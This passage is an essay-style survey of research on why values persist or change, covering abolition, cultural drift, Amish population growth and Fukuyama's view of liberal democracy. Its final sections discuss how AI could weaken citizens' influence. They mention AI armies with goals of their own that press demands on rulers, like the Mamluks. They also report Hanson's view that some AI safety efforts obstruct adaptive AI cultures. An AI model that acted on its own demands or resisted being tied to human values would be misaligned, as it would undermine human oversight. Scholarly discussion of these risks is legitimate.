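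Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) studied the plough, which takes more upper-body strength than a hoe and so gave men an advantage in farm work. They found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs have less equal views of men and women today, and that fewer of the women work outside the home. The pattern also holds among immigrants' children raised in the same country, most of whom never farmed.

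Giuliano and Nunn (2021) studied when traditions persist. What worked for your grandparents will probably work for you if the climate stays much the same from one generation to the next, but it is a worse guide if the climate keeps changing. Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors lived with a climate that varied more across generations, from AD 500 to 1900, now attach less importance to tradition.

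Economists have published many such results, often with statistics that seem to rule out chance. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that these statistics often overstate the evidence. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a map of incomes in Germany would show a few broad regions of rich towns and a few of poor ones. A map of medieval heresy trials would also show a few broad regions with many trials or few, and with so few regions, the two patterns can easily match by accident. The usual formulas treat two hundred towns as two hundred separate pieces of evidence, when there may be only a handful.

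Kelly tested this by generating pairs of random maps with no connection between them. A t statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the uncertainty about it, should exceed 2 by chance only about one time in twenty. When places resembled each other over moderate distances, it exceeded 2 nearly half the time. When the maps used the locations of interwar German towns and the resemblance faded over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of the comparisons gave a t statistic above 5. Kelly then took the main result from each of 27 published studies, including those on pogroms and the plough, and replaced one of the real variables with equally smooth random noise. Only about a quarter of the results held up.

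There are some good defences of these studies. Kelly tested only the leading result of each study, before any adjustment for other differences between places, and says that the exercise does not disprove any of them. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns with close neighbours, which removes much of the problem. The evidence from immigrants' children separates ancestry from the place where people now live, though the ancestral countries are still neighbours. Several studies had already used a standard correction for resemblance between neighbours, but Kelly finds that it still makes results look too strong when places are clustered together. Conley and Kelly (2024) return to the problem in *The standard errors of persistence*, and different corrections can give very different answers for the same data. It seems likely that some values do persist for centuries, but the published studies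 probably exaggerate how often.

Even if a result of this kind is sound, it concerns differences between places, which can last while values change everywhere. Women in countries with a history of plough farming can vote, own property and divorce, as few of their female ancestors could, and still be less likely to have a job than women elsewhere. Even differences that fade slowly can be gone by the far future. Suppose a tenth of a difference remains after 600 years. At the same rate, a hundredth remains after 1,200 years and one part in ten billion after 6,000. If Giuliano and Nunn are right that unstable conditions weaken people's attachment to tradition, values that lasted for centuries among medieval farmers may fade sooner among people who live in very different conditions from their grandparents.

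## What makes values change?

How long a change in values lasts depends on what caused it. If people turned against slavery and torture because they worked out that both were wrong, they would probably keep most of what they had learned, much as doctors have kept the discovery that germs cause disease. If people changed their minds because they had become rich, a long period of poverty could bring the old attitudes back. And if the new values spread because societies that held them beat or outgrew the others, those values will last until another set does better.

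### Moral discovery

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that values have become more liberal around the world because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a moral outlook rather than markets and elections. It holds that people are moral equals, that each deserves respect, and that needless violence and coercion are wrong. He points out that the murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Over the same centuries, governments abandoned torture, let women vote and gave up most of their colonies. Huemer doesn't think chance can explain why these changes fit together, went in the same direction for centuries and reached nearly every country.

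In his explanation, most people take their moral views from their culture, but a few are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of its errors, without having to see the whole moral truth. They propose reforms that are not too far from current opinion, and others listen because such people are often writers or politicians. The next generation of reformers starts from the views that result. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once toleration among believers was normal, it was easier to extend it to atheists.

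One difficulty is that injustice itself cannot cause people to act. Huemer answers that numbers don't cause anything either, yet mathematicians come to agree about them. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery made its abolition likely.

Hanson thinks the same steady trend is evidence against discovery as the cause. Someone who reasons well can't predict which way they will next change their mind, because if they could, they would change it now. Discovery should therefore make opinion wander unpredictably, and centuries of movement in one direction must have a steadily changing cause, such as growing wealth. This is a good objection to a theory about ideal reasoners, but Huemer's theory is about badly biased people who correct themselves slowly, which could produce a long trend.

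A more damaging reply, from Hopster's *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), is that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality influenced each other, India's independence movement inspired others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a world war. Hopster also thinks that people can change their values by reasoning without discovering any moral truth. People dislike treating similar cases differently, so a dog owner who condemns dog fighting may start to worry about factory farming. But the dog owner could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is fine, so the desire for consistency doesn't determine which way values change.

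In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved to adjust their moral concern to signs of danger. Where disease, scarcity and raids by outsiders are common, people tend to limit their concern to their own group. Where life is safer, they can reason about the interests of strangers and build institutions that protect those interests. Huemer rejects a similar idea, that the same genes make people illiberal when poor and liberal when secure. He sees no reason why evolution would have produced such genes, and notes that aristocrats were secure but oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell have an answer to the first objection, since strangers could bring disease but also useful trade. The second is not a serious problem for them either, because they regard security as a condition for moral progress, not a guarantee of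 it.

They are less optimistic than Huemer. They think moral progress could reverse if conditions got worse, or if leaders merely persuaded people that they were in danger. Huemer wrote in 2016 that democracy seemed about to take over the world, but by the end of 2025 the V-Dem Institute counted more autocracies than democracies. This decline is consistent with their view that progress depends on conditions, though a decade is too short to refute Huemer's theory, which is about centuries.

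### Wealth and technology

Hanson thinks reasoning matters much less. In his view, attitudes mostly follow wealth and technology, and people find the arguments convincing once their circumstances have changed. His claim about wealth and technology is related to Morris's claim about energy.

If practical circumstances can change values without new arguments, disapproval of sex before marriage should have weakened once contraception made pregnancy easier to avoid. This is roughly what happened in the United States, which approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. About two-thirds of Americans told Gallup in 1969 that sex before marriage was wrong, and fewer than half said so in 1973. In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014), the economists Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner argue that parents and churches had taught girls to be ashamed of sex because a birth outside marriage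 could ruin them, and that better contraception gave parents and churches less reason to do so.

Contraception is a much weaker explanation for family size. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State that fertility among nearly all groups of Americans had fallen to just over two children per woman in the 1930s, long before the pill. Japan did not approve the pill until 1999, when women there were already having about 1.3 children on average.

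The Amish are a Christian group, mostly in the rural United States, who restrict their use of modern technology and avoid most forms of birth control. Yet in one Ohio settlement their fertility fell by as much as the national rate, though from a much higher level, according to Marginal Revolution's *Toward a Jungian theory of Amish fertility?* (2018), which draws on Stone's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018). Stone had attributed the American decline to contraceptives and cultural change, but notes that the Amish also have farms and businesses that must make money, and that most of them think it acceptable to space out births. Wasao, Anderson and Mpody (2021), in *The persistently high fertility of a North American population*, link a slow decline among Ohio Amish partly to a fall in the number of farming families.

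Other evidence supports a broad version of Hanson's claim. *A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* (Calles and Vogl, 2026) found that women's education and the move out of farming were the strongest predictors of falling fertility. But attitudes can also shift when contraceptive technology hardly changes. *Falling Fertility*, a study of high-income countries, reports that people's ideal number of children fell from 2.42 to 2.31 between 2012 and 2022, when good contraception was already easy to get. More people had come to see children as a limit on their parents' freedom, and more approved of mothers of young children having jobs. Contraception probably loosened sexual morals, but it was not the main reason people wanted smaller families.

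### Selection between cultures

Values can also spread through conquest or imitation, without anyone finding them convincing or convenient. Spain's conquests made most of Latin America Catholic. Japan's rulers copied European laws and uniforms after 1868 because European states were powerful. Imitators pick up useless habits along with useful ones. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that men all over the world wear suits and play football because other countries copied the British when Britain was the richest country.

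Differences in birth rates are a third, slower form of selection, but they are unlikely to have caused the liberal trend. As Huemer points out, nothing suggests that supporters of democracy had more children than supporters of dictatorship over the last two hundred years, or that racists in the 1960s started having fewer children than other people. Conquest and imitation are more likely causes. If they were the main causes, liberal values will last as long as liberal countries win their wars and seem worth copying.

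Recent moral history may be partly a matter of luck. A passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, describes Hitler's rise and Germany's defeat as "pretty random events" and concludes that the cultural changes they caused were random too. Hopster agrees that Europe's experience of Nazi rule helped to spread liberal values after 1945. A different outcome might have helped other values spread.

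### Why did slavery end?

The abolition of slavery is a good test because it was nearly universal. If moral discovery was the main cause, the timing is odd, because the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slaveholding in the fourth century and Christians went on owning slaves for well over a thousand years. Hopster, following the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, argues that abolitionists succeeded only when people could see wage labour as a workable alternative.

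Slavery seems to have been still profitable when it was abolished, which counts against the simplest economic explanation for its end. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as the Caribbean plantations declined, but Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still doing well when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Slavery also remained profitable in the American South until the Civil War. When Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, which it probably wouldn't have done if slavery had been ending anyway.

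Other historians see a less direct link with capitalism. David Brion Davis thought that attacking slavery helped employers present wage labour as fair. Thomas Haskell argued that long-distance trade taught people to think about the remote effects of their actions, so that someone in Manchester began to see a slave's suffering in Jamaica as their concern. Both accounts fit Britain but not the Netherlands, which had been a nation of merchants for even longer, yet had only a weak abolition movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

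Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) puts much more weight on particular events. Many people in Britain disliked slavery before the 1770s but did nothing about it. During the American Revolution, the British and the colonists accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after losing the war the British were eager to show that their nation was still virtuous. The antislavery campaign led by Quakers and evangelical Anglicans gave them a way to do it. Brown thinks that without the war the campaign might have come much later and taken a different form, or not come at all.

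The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His main example of moral change is abolition, which he traces to religious dissenters, according to Reason's review of the book, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. He thinks slavery could quite plausibly have remained legal and common in a world with modern technology. The twentieth century offers some support for this view, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work in industrial economies.

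Brown and MacAskill have more trouble explaining why so many other countries also abolished slavery. Slaves in what is now Haiti freed themselves in a revolt that began in 1791, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861 without a Quaker campaign. MacAskill's best answer is that most countries did not abolish slavery independently. The British navy seized slave ships, British diplomats pressed other governments for treaties, and rulers who wanted to look civilised copied Britain. Fifty countries that copied one example count as little more than one piece of evidence, and Kelly found a similar problem with the German towns. This weakens Huemer's argument from worldwide agreement, but it also leaves only a few independent cases, so nobody can be confident that abolition was unlikely.

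Selection explains the spread of abolition much better than its beginning. Union armies ended slavery in the American South, but their victory does not explain why so many northerners had come to hate it. The most plausible account is that wage labour made abolition affordable, a particular campaign won over Parliament, and Britain used its power to spread abolition abroad. Only the first of these seems likely to have happened in almost any version of modern history.

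### Cultural drift

Hanson believes that selection between cultures worked well until about three hundred years ago and has since largely broken down. In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), he compares the process to driving a car, which stays on the road if it is slow, the bends are gentle and the steering works, but will crash if enough of these conditions get worse.

His argument applies only to things that people can't easily change on their own. A company can try a new way of making shoes, and its rivals will copy it if it works. Hanson accepts that this kind of innovation is faster than ever. But a family can't have its own marriage law or decide what earns respect. In an interview, Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he gives the example of selling organs, which only Iran allows. If that is a good idea, the rest of the world has little chance of finding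 out. He thinks norms like these improve mainly when whole cultures thrive or fail, and that the world therefore needs many cultures. He compares this to industries, where many small firms innovate more than a few big ones.

By his account, the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people. War, famine and disease were common, so if a village adopted a harmful custom, its neighbours might soon take its place. Villagers tried to live as their parents had. Their surroundings changed slowly, with the world's population doubling about once every thousand years.

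Since then, governments have turned peasants into citizens of a few hundred nations, and the elites of those nations have come to resemble one another. Cultures rarely die out, because people are richer, healthier and more often at peace. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so norms have to adapt faster. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with a society's survival. Hanson expects that fewer cultures, weaker selection and faster internal change will make shared norms maladaptive, so that people who follow them leave fewer descendants. This drift is partly random and partly the return to forager habits. His main evidence is low fertility, but he also suspects that drift has contributed to mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation.

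Hanson's claim that cultures have become less varied is the easiest to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. The World Values Survey found that countries had moved further apart on most of the questions it repeated. Hanson could answer that he means elites and the norms they enforce, which the survey doesn't measure separately. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, he says the trend over centuries is clearly towards integration. One reader replies that European elites were also very alike under Rome and again in the Catholic Middle Ages, and later split. Another argues that norms can improve without any culture dying. For example, researchers had long recommended working from home, but it became common only after a pandemic forced people to try it.

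Hanson forecasts that the world's population will peak and then fall, and that innovation will nearly stop because there will be fewer people to invent things. In Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that a bit more than half a century's worth of progress remains at past rates. Meanwhile, the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have large families and retain most of their children as members. He expects them to dominate the world in a few centuries, then grow rich and form a global culture of their own, which will start to drift as well.

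### Two hundred years of Amish growth

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. It gives a doubling time of about 20 years, but its recent figures imply somewhat slower growth. If the population keeps doubling every *d* years, it will be 421,200 × 2^(200/d) after 200 years.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Amish in 2226 |
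|---|---|---|
| The usual rule of thumb | 20 years | 431 million |
| Growth from 2017 to 2026 | 22.3 years | 211 million |
| Growth from 2025 to 2026 | 28.1 years | 58 million |

The first figure is larger than the current population of the United States, and the last is smaller than Italy's. A single year's growth is not very reliable. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) notes that the estimate for Holmes County, Ohio, one of the two largest settlements, fell slightly, perhaps because families moved away or because of how researchers counted them. The Amish would reach eight billion, about the current world population, in roughly 280 years at the fastest of these rates and 400 at the slowest.

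Amish growth depends on both births and retention. Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85% of people born Amish stay, so each woman has about 3.05 daughters, of whom about 2.6 remain Amish. If mothers are on average 28 years older than their daughters, and nearly all the daughters survive, the population doubles about every 20 years, which matches the rule of thumb.

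Small changes in fertility and retention have large effects over two centuries. If Amish women had an average of four children and 60% of those children stayed Amish, each woman would have 1.2 daughters who stayed. The population would double about every 106 years and reach only 1.5 million in 2226. With three children per woman and the same retention, it would shrink.

According to *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022), a high-fertility group shrinks when *p* × *F* is less than 1, unless enough outsiders join. Here *F* is the number of daughters each woman in the group has, and *p* is the share of those daughters who keep the group's ways. In one of the paper's examples, the whole population declines even though the fertile group gains converts. Women in that group have 1.2 daughters each and 80%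 of those daughters stay, while other women have 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters join the fertile group.

They also found that fertility is falling in most groups where it is high. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups into which they divided Indian women. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

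The Amish have resisted this trend better than almost anyone, but not completely. High land prices push families out of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and Amish America reports that several new church factions have formed there, some much more progressive. Any faction that took up driving would no longer count as Amish in these statistics. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suggests that growing Amish groups might rediscover liberal values and split, until the liberal part was again the majority. A much larger Amish population would also face problems that a small one can leave to its neighbours. The Amish refuse to fight in wars, so an Amish majority would have to decide who would defend the country.

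Hanson compares the Amish with the early Christians, whose numbers he says doubled about as fast for three centuries and who took over the Roman Empire. But Christianity grew largely by converting outsiders, while Anderson found only 154 converts to the Amish in the last 70 or 80 years.

On the other side, *Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) models parents who choose both how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture. In its simulations, groups with high fertility and high retention gain ground until the total population grows again. Hanson is unsure how soon that would happen. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that this kind of selection did not seem to rescue the Greek and Roman empires during centuries of decline. He has also called his Amish forecast a naive projection on Overcoming Bias. He does not claim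 that it is very likely, only that it is more likely than any other equally specific scenario. That may be true, but it is a modest claim, because every specific scenario for 2226 is very unlikely.

### What does "maladaptive" mean for a value?

Biologists can count offspring, but it is less clear what to count for values, because they can spread between people without anyone being born. The Catholic priesthood has survived for centuries by recruiting new members, even though priests have had few children. A commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguishes a culture's ability to spread from its members' ability to have children. Another commenter there argues that, judged by ability to spread, peasant cultures were the maladaptive ones, since they lost to modern culture.

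Hanson replies that people are biological, and that anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs to have descendants. That is a good reason for someone who cares about their own family line, but a weaker one for someone who wants free speech to survive and doesn't mind whose grandchildren defend it. Still, a culture that survives by recruiting outsiders needs other groups to keep having children, and it will be in trouble if those groups learn to keep their children from leaving.

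It is also unclear who should see drift as a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should, and the loss would matter only to people who already valued liberal culture. Hanson largely accepts this. He says he wants those people to see that their culture is in danger, and adds that the fall of such a widespread culture would do a great deal of damage.

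The link between population and innovation is disputed too. Nothing Human notes that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Even if innovation slowed, liberal institutions would not necessarily fail, though voters might become less tolerant in a shrinking economy.

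### If human-level AI comes first

Hanson's forecast assumes that AI does not reach human level before innovation stops. He accepts that digital minds able to replace human workers would solve the population problem. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the Amish would number only about 2.4 million in fifty years, so there is plenty of time for human-level AI to arrive and overturn the forecast.

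It is less certain whether AI would also end cultural drift. Digital minds might inherit human norms, and easy communication might make their cultures even more alike than ours. But Hanson expects competition to push digital minds' wages down to subsistence, which would restore strong selection. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let markets shape AI cultures more freely than human ones. He thinks people might prevent this if they loved AIs enough to protect them from competition, or feared them enough to tie them to human values. He therefore counts some AI safety efforts as an obstacle.

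A commenter on the post asks why humans should want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. Hanson's remedy might well produce cultures that last, but it gives little reason to expect that those cultures would keep liberal institutions.

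## Why did liberal democracy arise, and will its causes last?

Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy is the final form of government because he thought it no longer had a serious rival. Communism had been the last ideology that large numbers of people saw as a better way to run a modern country. He expected wars, coups and elections to continue, and his argument does not depend on who wins wars or on birth rates.

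He adapted the idea from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia. According to Prospect, Kojève knew that wars and revolutions had continued after that, but he thought nobody would improve on the principle of equal freedom and dignity, so it would eventually win everywhere.

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama gave two reasons why liberal democracy might last. First, modern science pushes every country that wants to be rich or well defended towards an industrial economy with educated workers. Second, people want others to recognise them as equals, and a king or a ruling party cannot offer that recognition to everyone. He also warned that citizens of a peaceful and prosperous democracy might get bored and turn against it.

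### The record since 1989

Fukuyama says in a 2026 Berliner Morgenpost interview, *„Trump ist eindeutig autoritär“*, that the number of democracies rose from about 35 to more than 100, but that democracy has been in retreat since about 2008.

The V-Dem Institute reports that the share of the world's people living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, while the share in liberal democracies fell from 17% to 7%. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. The average country was about as democratic as in 1995, but the average person lived under a government about as democratic as in 1978. The decline is larger when measured by person because four of the five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) count as autocracies.

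A separate index covers 137 developing and post-communist countries and leaves out most of the rich, long-established democracies. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How to halt democracy erosion* reports that only 63 of the 137 were still democracies, after a steady twenty-year decline. Both indexes rely on experts' judgments, but two separate teams are unlikely to have found the same decline by mistake.

These figures are evidence against the expectation that democracy would keep spreading. They are weaker evidence against Fukuyama's claim about rivals, given the types of government involved. Most of the figures come from V-Dem's report, as cited by the analysis site Re: Russia.

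| Type of government, 2025 | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 billion |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 billion |
| Electoral autocracy, with unfair multi-party elections | 57 | 3.8 billion |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 billion |

Most autocracies hold elections but do not allow the opposition to win. Eighteenth-century kings had no need to do this. Some rulers use elections to find out who opposes them, but many also seem to think they have to look democratic, which suggests they have no other ideal to appeal to. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, notes that the present decline of democracy is slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century.

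Fukuyama still sees no obvious next stage after liberal democracy, and he told Berliner Morgenpost that China, Iran and Russia do not represent one. But he has changed his account of how democracy lasts. He told Prospect that the end of history may turn out to be "a sort of cyclical thing", in which people who have never lived under a dictatorship forget why it was bad, try something illiberal, and return to democracy after they find out. The opposition's victory in the American midterm elections of November 2026 pleased him, and he rates his reaction as ten out of ten in The UnPopulist's *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*.

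Fukuyama would admit he was wrong if China's system proved more successful, according to Newsbomb's *Από το τέλος της ιστορίας στον τελευταίο άνθρωπο*, a Greek report of an interview with the Guardian. So he does accept a test of his claim, which may otherwise seem impossible to refute because it survives both the spread and the retreat of democracy. The test is fair for this century but not for the far future, when new rivals to democracy could appear. A well-read person in 1500 could have surveyed every large state in the world and concluded that monarchy had no serious rival.

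Fukuyama himself limits the claim. He told Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that technology drives history, so political forms cannot stop changing unless technology does. If he is right, the future of liberal democracy depends on which conditions produced it and whether new technology will remove them, as well as on whether it is the best system on offer.

### Weak rulers

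The political scientist David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that government by consent is ancient and arose separately in many parts of the world. The Huron of North America and the Mexican state of Tlaxcala both governed themselves through councils. Weak rulers accepted councils. A chief had to ask for what he wanted if he did not know how much his people harvested, had no officials to collect a share, and could not stop families from moving away.

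Chinese emperors could collect taxes much more effectively because their officials surveyed land and recorded who owed what. Stasavage estimates that the Song dynasty collected around a tenth of China's output in the eleventh century, while the kings of England and France collected about a hundredth of their countries' output in 1300. European kings who wanted more revenue had to call assemblies and bargain, so weak tax administration was a major reason Europe developed parliaments.

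Stasavage also thinks it matters whether a strong assembly or a large bureaucracy came first. In England, Parliament was already strong when the state acquired a large bureaucracy, so it could control the officials. Where the bureaucracy came first, as in China, rulers could do without assemblies, and autocracy tended to last.

AI could give any ruler the knowledge of what everyone produces and enough officials to collect a share, both of which the chief lacked. On Stasavage's account, this would be worse for people who now live under autocracy than for people in established democracies, where parliaments would at least have existed before rulers gained these abilities.

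### The vote as a promise

Weak rulers cannot be the whole explanation, because by 1900 European governments had plenty of officials and soldiers, yet they were giving the vote to more and more poor men. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson try to explain why in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, as Goldstein and Salib describe it, a rich elite decides how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor, and the poor can accept the result or revolt.

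The poor can revolt only when the government is weak, such as after a lost war or during a slump. At such times the elite would rather pay them than risk a revolution that would destroy much of what it owns. But the poor know that the payments will stop once the government recovers. They may not get another chance for years, so they reject the offer and revolt, although a lasting deal would have been better for both sides. The elite can make the deal last by giving the poor the vote. The median voter, the one in the middle of the range of incomes, then sets the tax every year, and the elite can take the vote back only by a coup or with broad consent.

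A simplified version shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that taxes can bring the poor at most 100 coins a year, that a revolution would bring them 30 a year after all the destruction, and that one year in ten offers a chance to revolt. Without the vote, the elite pays only in dangerous years. If people value a coin next year at 95% of a coin now, that promise is worth the same to the poor as a steady 14.5 coins a year, so they revolt. With the vote they can get 100 a year and have no reason to. In general, a promise without the vote prevents revolt only if

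T × (1 − β(1 − q)) ≥ R

where *T* is the largest yearly payment, *R* is the yearly value of a revolution, *q* is the chance that a given year offers an opening, and *β* is the value of a coin next year relative to one now.

Oddly, this means the poor need the vote less if they are a constant threat. With these numbers, once chances to revolt come more often than about one year in four, the elite has to pay so regularly that its promise is good enough without the vote. This might help explain why imperial Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before its government answered to parliament.

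The history partly fits the model. Lord Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent revolution, but the act he passed the next year left most working men without a vote. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every move to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choices by rulers, including attempts to prevent revolution, could explain at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered, for example by calling an election they expected to win or starting a war they lost. Fear of revolt was probably one important cause among several.

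### If revolt becomes impossible

If the poor can never revolt, *q* is zero and the elite has no reason to pay them anything or let them vote. Existing democracies would not collapse immediately, since the elite would still need a coup to end them. But autocrats would lose one of their main reasons to democratize. The blunders Treisman describes would also matter less, because a ruler who loses a war or ignores a protest loses power only if somebody can take it. Few new democracies would replace the ones that failed.

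Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become impossible, though they accept that governments may get much better at spotting a rebellion early. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Leaders would then have more to fear from citizens, and a credible promise to share wealth would be worth more than it is now.

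Cheap weapons are not a good substitute for the threat of revolution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, though. The poor in the model are a majority who act together and can govern if they win. A few people with an engineered virus could kill millions without being able to govern, and higher taxes on the rich might not satisfy them. A government that feared such people might well respond by surveilling everyone more closely, and many voters would support it.

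Goldstein and Salib's other reply is that a ruler who uses AIs to suppress revolt has to keep those AIs content if they have goals of their own, much as earlier elites had to satisfy the poor. AIs with little wealth might themselves want taxes and transfers.

Something similar happened to rulers who used slave soldiers. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from abroad and trained them as an army, the Mamluks, with no ties to the local population. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took the throne, and ruled for more than 250 years. Egyptian peasants gained no say in government, because the danger to the ruler had never come from them. An AI army with its own demands might keep rulers just as vulnerable, but they could meet its demands without giving people anything.

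### What governments need from their citizens

Even peaceful citizens can put pressure on a government that needs their work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them. Freedom and private property were good for growth, and growth made states powerful. He thinks citizens have much less direct control over their governments than they suppose, so a good deal of this treatment could end if AI did their work.

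*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, gives a longer version of the argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can run without people. AI could gradually remove the second reason, without a machine rebellion or a sudden takeover. Each company or ministry would replace people with AI that was cheaper and better, and those that refused would fall behind.

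About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AIs did nearly all the work, most income would go to whoever owned or controlled them, and firms would have less reason to make things for everyone else. People might still live well on investments or state payments while losing most of their influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI firms could bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could not afford enough of either.

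Culture has depended on people in a different way, because beliefs needed living followers to survive. Selection between cultures therefore set a rough limit on how harmful a belief could become. AIs that write, recommend content and talk to one another could keep a ruinous belief going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training material for later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

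States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need made rulers more responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues add that it gave states a reason to educate people and extend political rights. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AIs for policing and paperwork would lose much less by ignoring voters. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

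People gain from being needed only if they can refuse, by striking, emigrating or working for someone else. Cotton planters needed their slaves, and Stalin needed miners and soldiers, but these people had little power to refuse. Acemoglu makes this point about the decades after 1945 in a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Firms that wanted to make more cars or fridges had to hire more workers, and because unions and democratic governments prevented them from using force or fraud, they had to raise wages. He thinks automation has been weakening this link between production and wages since about 1980. Between then and 2014, the real wages of American men with no more than a high-school education fell in almost every year.

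The argument about need therefore explains less of the past than Duvenaud suggests, but it may still be right about the future, because workers nobody needs cannot gain much by refusing to work, however free they are.

*Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts also assume that AI progress will continue without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Even if it does, Goldstein and Salib think the effect on wages is hard to predict. If there is more valuable work than AIs can do, people could still earn good money on tasks that would be wasteful to give to an AI, just as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. Duvenaud answers that employing people would be too much trouble, just as few firms would hire a twelve-year-old to do important work, even at a dollar an hour. His answer becomes more convincing as the gap in ability between AIs and people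 grows.

### Taxing AI income

Goldstein and Salib reply that even if human labour does become almost worthless, voters do not want to starve, and in a democracy they can tax the owners of AI and share out the money. This should be easier than redistribution is today, because nearly everyone would want it. People with money would still be the main customers, so firms would go on making what those customers wanted, whether people or AI did the work.

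This answers the worry about starvation well, but keeping people's present share of economic influence would be harder. To replace wages in full, the American government would have to hand out about 60% of national output before paying for anything else. Taxes in rich countries now average about a third of output. If AI made the economy ten times larger, handing out a much smaller share would make everyone rich, but the owners of AI or the AIs themselves would then make most spending decisions. Acemoglu also told Mounk that he knows of no society that has shared its prosperity widely for long without rising wages and employment.

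Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. If people live on government payments, the government has power over them, and they lose the power over it that came from paying taxes. They compare this with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil money and so have little need to listen to their citizens.

Goldstein and Salib think this comparison is a mistake. They return to the economist Hazem Beblawi's 1987 analysis of rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. For Beblawi, a rentier state lives mainly on rents from abroad that only a few of its people help to produce, and a large rent from inside the country is not enough. In the Gulf, the state owns the oil and sells it to foreigners, so it does not have to persuade anyone to pay tax. A country that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners,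 who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production. Goldstein and Salib see little difference between taxing this capital and taxing labour.

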